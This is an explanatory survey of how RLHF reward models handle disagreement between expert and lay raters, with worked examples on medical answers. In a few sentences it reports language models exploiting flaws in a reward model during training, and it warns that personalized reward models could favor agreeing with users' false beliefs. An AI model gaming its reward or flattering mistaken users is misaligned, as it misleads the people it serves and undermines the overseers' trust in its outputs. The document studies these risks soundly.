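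They tried this with up to eight models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four models usually matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one winner could. That comparison favors the sets, because a model that always picks a winner has to predict 100% or 0% for a pair that split 3–1, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 75%. A better test would compare the sets with one Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels.

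The reward models in a set don't necessarily correspond to real groups of raters, because pairwise votes alone are not enough to identify hidden types of rater. A model that seems to reflect physicians' preferences may combine the preferences of several kinds of rater.

Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate language model with each reward model. A developer could then show users several answers, combine the answers into one, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Picking at random preserves variety but gives many people an answer they don't want. If 75% of users want A and 25% want B, always giving A suits 75% of them, while choosing at random in those proportions suits an average of $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$.

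### What a variance leaves out

If experts give an answer a 5 and an equal number of lay people give it a 3, the mean rating is 4 and the variance is 1. If the experts give it a 3 and the lay people a 5, the mean and variance are the same. Even if a reward model predicted both numbers perfectly, we couldn't tell from them which group would like the answer more.

The variance also increases when raters are careless or a physician overlooks a wrong dose. Zhang and colleagues' reward models cannot identify the cause for a particular pair. Huang and colleagues give inconsistent pairs less weight in training, but that does not separate mistakes from differences in standards either.

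A shortage of training data can also look like disagreement. A reward model trained on few questions about a rare disease may predict a wide spread for an answer that every specialist would accept. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread to represent hidden context, not gaps in the training data.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, describes methods that predict a separate distribution of ratings for each social group. These methods can show which groups disagree, but they require information about who the raters are.

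### What should the language model do with a divided pair?

A developer can train the language model on average scores, penalize answers with a large spread, have the model ask the user what they want, or leave out training pairs on which raters disagree.

#### Average or penalize?

Suppose experts give one answer a 5 and an equal number of lay people give it a 2, while everybody gives a second answer a 3.3. The first answer has the higher average, 3.5, but its standard deviation is 1.5. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average lowers the first answer's score to 2.9 and leaves the second at 3.3, so the second wins. That may be wise if the low ratings reflect a danger in the first answer, but it is a mistake if they reflect unfamiliar vocabulary.

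Wang and colleagues used the same penalty to choose among finished answers. It improved accuracy in every test, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also found that pessimistic scores led to better choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar discount during training, but its estimates of human disagreement come from hand-crafted annotations.

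The evidence on language models trained with these rewards is limited. Wang and colleagues trained copies of one language model with three reward models. The copy trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for the copies trained with single-score models and 59.4 before this training. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, it scored 2.0, compared with 1.3 and 1.0. The gains over the single-score models are small, and Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the sampled scores for this kind of training, which discards the spread. The experiment therefore suggests that the diffusion model is a good reward model, but not that the spread itself helped.

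When Fang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with their threshold method, the quality of its answers stayed high throughout training. With a plain mean-variance model or a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, quality soon fell as the language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Predicting a variance therefore did not by itself prevent the decline. The quality scores came from another reward model, so the experiment does not show whether people would have preferred the answers.

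#### Ask the user

When raters disagree because they imagined different users, the natural response is for the chatbot to ask a question. It could ask about a patient's age and other medication before discussing a painkiller. This would not help with most divided pairs, because unclear prompts account for only about a fifth of them in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

Automated evaluation can also discourage clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge score responses to unclear prompts. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification. They also used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In six cases, a model asked for clarification of an unclear prompt, and its response lost five times.

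These results show only what an LLM judge rewards, which may not be what users want. A user may find a question annoying if one reply could have covered both possibilities. A fair test would let the conversation continue and ask the user to rate the final answer. Zhang and colleagues did not train a language model to ask questions.

#### Set divided pairs aside

LLM judges usually pick a winner even when raters disagree about which response is better. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed. They recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general benchmarks so that a model doesn't lose points for a defensible policy, such as refusing a risky request.

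Wang and colleagues raised their model's accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1% by leaving out the 30% of helpfulness pairs with the most uncertain predictions. An ordinary reward model could also leave out the pairs with the smallest score gaps, but the paper's main results do not compare the two approaches.

Leaving pairs out of training is riskier than leaving them out of a benchmark. Users will still ask the questions that divided raters, and the language model will answer them using whatever it learned from other pairs. If experts and lay people disagree mostly about medical answers, removing those pairs would leave the model with less guidance on medical questions, where mistakes can do the most harm. The closest evidence in favor of removing pairs is the improvement Huang and colleagues reported, but part of it may come from the ties their method dropped. A direct test would train one language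 model without the pairs predicted to divide raters and another without the same number of randomly chosen pairs, then have experts and lay people judge the answers.

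## Should experts and lay users have separate reward models?

Separate reward models are worth training when experts and lay people consistently want different things and the developer knows whose preferences should count for a given answer. They prevent the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but someone still has to decide how much weight each group gets. For medical and legal answers, dividing the work by criterion looks more promising, with experts judging accuracy and safety and users judging clarity and tone. The evidence for both approaches is indirect, because most studies of group-specific reward models used simulated groups or groups unrelated to expertise.

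### What changes when the groups are separated

Suppose raters compare a warm answer with a drier, more precise one. Lay people make up 70% of the raters and prefer the warm answer 80% of the time. Experts make up the other 30% and prefer it 10% of the time. Overall, the warm answer gets $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=59\%$ of the votes.

| Reward model | Votes for the warm answer | Score gap in favor of the warm answer |
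|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 59% | 0.36 |
| Lay raters only | 80% | 1.39 |
| Experts only | 10% | −2.20 |
| Equal average of the lay and expert scores | – | −0.41 |

The warm answer scores higher under the pooled model, and the dry one scores higher under the equal average. Training can turn this into a large difference in behavior. If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer and $\beta=0.1$, a language model trained on the pooled scores writes the warm answer 97% of the time, while one trained on the averaged scores writes it 2% of the time.

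Pooling also weights each group by its share of the votes. If the developer had recruited equal numbers of experts and lay people, the warm answer would have received 45% of the votes and lost. The outcome therefore depended on the recruitment budget, perhaps without anyone noticing. With separate models, the developer has to choose the weights explicitly. The warm answer wins if the lay scores get more than 61% of the weight, but the developer can't tell from the ratings whether the right weight is 50%, 70% or the much higher share that lay people may have among the chatbot's users.

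The developer also has to choose whether to average vote shares or scores. If lay raters get 60% of the weight, averaging vote shares gives the warm answer 52%, so it wins, but averaging scores gives it a gap of −0.05, so it loses. Averaging scores also gives more influence to groups whose members agree. If a quarter of the lay votes were random clicks, the lay gap would shrink from 1.39 to 0.97, so careless lay raters would reduce the influence of careful ones.

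### From group models to individual models

The simplest design is to train a separate reward model on each group's votes. Both models then have to learn the preferences the groups share, such as preferring a relevant answer to an irrelevant one.

A shared model with group-specific parts avoids this duplication. All raters' votes train the main network, and each group has its own small final layer that turns the network's features into a score. In the example, both layers could use the same internal measure of warmth, with more warmth raising the lay score and lowering the expert score.

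Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, tested a related design on simulated robots. It is called a mixture of experts, although these "experts" are parts of a network and not people. Four of them score a robot's movement $m$, and the model combines their scores:

$$r(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(m)\,r_k(m)$$

The model had the highest average result on all three sets of tasks, two of which used crowdworkers' labels, though it was not the best on every task. Its weights $g_k(m)$ depend only on the movement, so it gives each movement a single score and cannot represent two people who disagree about the same movement. To represent disagreement between experts and lay people, the weights would have to depend on the rater as well.

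#### Inferring the groups

A developer who doesn't know which group each rater belongs to can try to infer it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this in four steps:

1. Start with one reward model for each group that is thought to exist.
2. Assign each rater to the model that gives that person's choices the highest probability.
3. Retrain each model on the votes of the raters assigned to it.
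4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the raters, with 30 training users in each of two groups. After four rounds, the method had sorted all the users into the correct groups. Real people would be harder to sort, because GPT-4 was following written descriptions of what to prefer, and real groups are rarely the same size.

The method also has to know which votes came from the same person, because vote shares alone do not reveal the groups.

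#### One model per person

Other methods do without groups. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps one shared reward model and converts its score $r$ into a prediction of the score that person $j$ would give, using a slope $a_j$ and an offset $b_j$:

$$s_j = a_j\,r + b_j$$

A few ratings give only a rough estimate of these numbers, so Raj moves each person's estimates towards the average for everybody. The weight on the person's own estimate is

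$$\omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much people really differ and $V_j$ is the uncertainty of the person's estimate. When the two are equal, the result is halfway between the person's own estimate and the average. If the person then provides four times as many ratings, $V_j$ falls to a quarter and the weight rises to 80%.

On 1,394 real users from PRISM, the typical error in predicting a score from 0 to 100 was 25.5 points with one conversion for everybody and 23.3 with this method. Fitting each person separately, without moving the estimates towards the average, gave 23.7. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scores does not change which of two answers scores higher. The method can therefore account for a physician's strictness, but not for a physician's dislike of warm answers.

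Changing the ranking requires a model of what each person values. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) gives the reward model a description of the user, and *P-GenRM* (2026) infers a persona and the criteria that person would apply. There seems to be room for improvement, since even the best general-purpose model stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of user-specific preferences.

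The main obstacle is a shortage of data. *SynthesizeMe!* started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 13,383 users and kept only the 131 users whose votes were suitable for personalization. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt to a new person from a few examples, had an average of six conversations for each PRISM user. Few physicians or lawyers would rate enough answers in each subject for a developer to model them individually.

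Individual reward models could also learn to favor responses that agree with their users' false beliefs. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can create echo chambers.

### Should the worst-served group come first?

A developer can try to protect whichever group is served worst instead of averaging. Chakraborty and colleagues first showed why a small group might need protection by training a single reward model on votes from two simulated groups with different preferences and varying the groups' relative sizes.

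| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to push accuracy for the minority below chance. A developer could easily miss this, because if the test votes had the same 10-to-1 mix as the training votes, overall accuracy would be 69%, the same as for the balanced model.

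Their solution, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the language model $\pi$ to raise the average reward of the group $u$ for which it is currently lowest:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model on 50 prompts. Averaged over three pairs of simulated groups, the minority's win rate was 45% with a pooled model trained on a 10-to-1 mix, 53% with one trained on equal groups, and 57% with MaxMin-RLHF. So almost two thirds of the improvement came from balancing the data, which a developer can do without a new method.

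#### The choice of a zero point

Unlike averaging, the max-min rule forces the developer to choose where zero is for each group's scores. The rule compares the *level* of one group's scores with the level of another's, but votes determine only the differences within each group's scores. In the example, the votes determine only that the lay model scores the warm answer 1.39 points above the dry one and that the expert model scores it 2.20 points below.

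| Answer that both groups score as zero | Best share of warm answers for the worse-off group |
|---|---|
| The dry answer | 0% |
| The warm answer | 100% |
| Neither, with zero halfway between the two | 50% |

These results ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A natural zero point for each group's scores is its average score for the reference model's answers. With this zero point, if there are only two possible answers and the groups prefer different ones, max-min would leave the language model unchanged, because any change would make one group worse off.

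Max-min helps when there is a third answer that both groups like. In another of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simulated majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A small language model trained with max-min learned to write short, positive reviews. A precise answer with a kind opening sentence might also suit both experts and lay people.

#### Real groups in five countries

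In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) compare losses instead of reward levels, which avoids the zero-point problem. During training, their method gives more weight to groups whose preferences the language model predicts badly. On survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, it improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. But they treated the most popular answer in each country as the preferred one, which removed all disagreement within countries. And the questions were about topics such as politics and religion, not the quality of AI answers.

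This method adds the group's name to the prompt so the language model can answer each group differently. Without the name, it would have to compromise between the groups. In the warm-answer example, the shared score gap that minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses is zero.

A group's loss can also be high because its votes are hard to predict, rather than because the model fits them poorly. Lay raters split 80/20 and experts 90/10, so even a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.50 on the lay votes and 0.33 on the expert votes. The method would therefore keep shifting weight to the lay group after the model had learned all it could from that group's votes.

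Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance, and suggest a setting to balance the two. They expect little benefit when groups are equally large and easy to learn. *MPO* (2025) adds that such methods can make training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

### Is it worth separating experts from lay people?

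#### Fewer labels for each model

Splitting the data leaves each reward model with fewer votes, and experts' votes cost more. Whether that matters depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose 100 people vote on the warm and dry answers, 30 of them experts. An estimate of the experts' preference from their 30 votes will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Pooling all 100 votes would give an estimate of 59% when the experts' true preference is 10%.

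Now suppose that 60% of lay people and 55% of experts prefer the warm answer. An estimate of the experts' preference is typically off by 9 points when it uses the experts' votes alone and by 6 when it pools both groups' votes. Pooling is therefore more accurate when the groups are this similar.

Raj's method of moving uncertain estimates towards the average would also work for groups. An expert model with few votes would stay close to the pooled model, so a developer wouldn't have to choose between separate and pooled models in advance. Some expert datasets, such as scientists' ratings of research ideas, are also large enough to train a useful reward model.

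#### Disagreement inside each group

An expert reward model may not represent any actual expert. Jha found that the two experts who rated each MultiPref pair disagreed half the time, and Jafari and colleagues studied psychiatrists whose different outlooks an average would blur. Halpern and colleagues make the same objection to groups in general, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

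Raj's results support this for how people use a rating scale. Of six personal characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically clear link with people's slopes or offsets, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. This doesn't rule out a link between education and which answers people prefer. The result is also weak evidence about physicians, whose general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench labels.

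Separate models can be useful even when raters within each group disagree, if knowing a rater's group helps predict their vote. In the original example, knowing the group reduces the average loss from 0.68 to 0.45. If 60% of one group and 55% of the other prefer the same response, it reduces the loss by only 0.001. There is no reason to separate the groups if the real group labels predict votes left out of training no better than shuffled labels do.

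#### Which model for which user?

A chatbot usually doesn't know whether a user is an expert. It could guess from the wording of a question, but guessing can be worse than treating everybody alike. Suppose that 10% of users are experts and that each group has the preferences in the example. Always giving the warm answer pleases 73% of users. Guessing perfectly would raise that to 81%, but guessing correctly 80% of the time for both groups would lower it to 69%, because many lay users would get the dry answer. Guessing helps only if it is right more than about 87% of the time.

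The chatbot could do better by switching only when it is very confident, or by letting users choose how technical they want the answer to be. Even then, the user's group may be the wrong basis for choosing a reward model. A patient who asks about metformin is a lay user, but a reward model trained on patients' ratings could favor an answer that leaves out the warning about contrast dye. The patient should decide how the answer reads, but has no special knowledge of whether it is safe.

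### Experts for accuracy, users for clarity

Dividing the work by criterion avoids this problem. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that raters can play three roles. They can apply the developer's standards to new cases, provide evidence about a fact, or decide a question with some authority because they represent the public. Developers should therefore split ratings into dimensions and choose raters, instructions and a way of combining votes for each.

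Whether a drug dose is correct is a question of fact, so Coyne would ask people with relevant expertise and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Agreement matters less when raters report a community's preferences, since a community can be divided. Coyne leaves tone largely to the developer because a company may decide how its product sounds, though users' ratings can show what customers like. Unlike tone, clarity is a question of fact, and patients are the best source of evidence on whether they understand an answer.

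In early experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found that combining pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Labeling each pair with the preference that applied helped to avoid this. The experiments did not compare experts with lay people, but they suggest that a reward model learns more from separate judgments of accuracy and clarity than from unexplained votes that mix the two.

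#### How health studies divide the work

Recent health studies differ in whom they ask about clarity:

- In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists judged accuracy, completeness and safety. The researchers took clarity off their list to avoid giving them too much to rate.
- In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated everything about diabetes advice, including its clarity and empathy, and so had to guess how a patient would react.
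- In *Ask Patients with Patience* (2025), patients rated how much medical jargon a chatbot used and how empathetic it felt.
- Afolabi and colleagues divided the criteria between physicians and lay people.

Afolabi and colleagues' results suggest that the criteria can conflict. ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, although the study had only 30 answers. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, mentions a similar conflict over tone: higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less scientific agreement and more potential for harm. Scoring each criterion separately lets a developer see such conflicts and decide how to handle them. None of these studies trained a reward model on the divided ratings, so it is unknown whether doing so would produce a better chatbot.

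#### A correct answer that patients cannot follow

Consider three answers to a question about metformin, with accuracy scored by physicians and clarity by patients, both from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but dense | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Clear, but leaves out a warning | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Clear and correct | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

Separate expert and lay reward models would show only that experts prefer the first answer to the second and that patients prefer the second to the first. The criterion scores also show why they disagree, and that the first answer needs to be rewritten and the second corrected. All the rules in the table favor the third answer, so training with any of them would reward the language model for writing it.

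If the third answer isn't available, the other two tie on both their average and their lower score. Setting a minimum accuracy score of 4 would rule out the second answer and select the dense one. That is safer, but a patient who can't follow the answer may still take the wrong dose. Also setting a minimum for clarity would reject both answers, which may be the right result if the developer can have them rewritten.

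Coyne admits that dividing the criteria does not settle how to weigh them. Kitch and Shah prove that when people combine criteria in a more complicated way than a weighted sum, even the best weighted sum can predict their overall ratings almost as badly as guessing. They also cite a study of how people would prioritize patients for kidney transplants, in which half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot represent.

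Even Kitch and Shah's looser assumption, that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating, may be wrong for medical advice. If an answer recommends a dangerous dose, making it clearer could do more harm because more patients would follow it. Clarity should therefore count only after an answer passes the accuracy check.

Clarity ratings have a weakness too, because a patient can find an answer easy to read and still misunderstand it. A developer could ask patients what they would do after reading the answer, and have a physician check whether that would be safe. The division also doesn't remove disagreement among experts, since the three psychiatrists had low agreement even on correctness.

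### Sending only some answers to experts

Experts don't have to judge every answer. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain its label is. It sets two uncertainty cut-offs so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. This reduced labeling costs by 78.5% in experiments. The guarantee makes sense only if each item has a correct label, so it suits questions about doses better than questions about tone.

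Other methods also choose which expert to ask. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) matches questions with individual domain experts, whose fees may differ, within a fixed budget. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) splits a task into smaller ones and assigns each to a suitable model or person. This would let a developer reserve physicians for the parts that need them.

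All of these methods depend on recognizing which items need an expert. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a language model labels the data, and a model then looks for likely errors to send to people. In principle, people need to check only as many items as the labeling model got wrong, but the search missed some errors, and the models trained on the resulting labels were slightly worse. Adding 10% to the budget for human checks nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets.

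Suppose that 100 of 1,000 medical answers contain a serious error, and that a filter catches 80 of them but also flags 90 sound answers. Experts then read the 170 flagged answers instead of all 1,000, but 20 errors get through. That trade-off could be acceptable for general chat but not for drug doses.

Disagreement among lay raters would be a poor filter on its own, because it misses the misconceptions that most of them share. The quality gap between the models that wrote the answers wouldn't help much either, because Jha found that experts and the crowd disagreed about as often when the gap was large as when it was small. Sending every answer on certain topics, such as drug doses or emergencies, to an expert would be safer. Experts should also read a random sample of the answers that the filter passed. In the example, a sample of 100 would contain two or three of the missed errors on average,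 enough for the developer to notice the problem.
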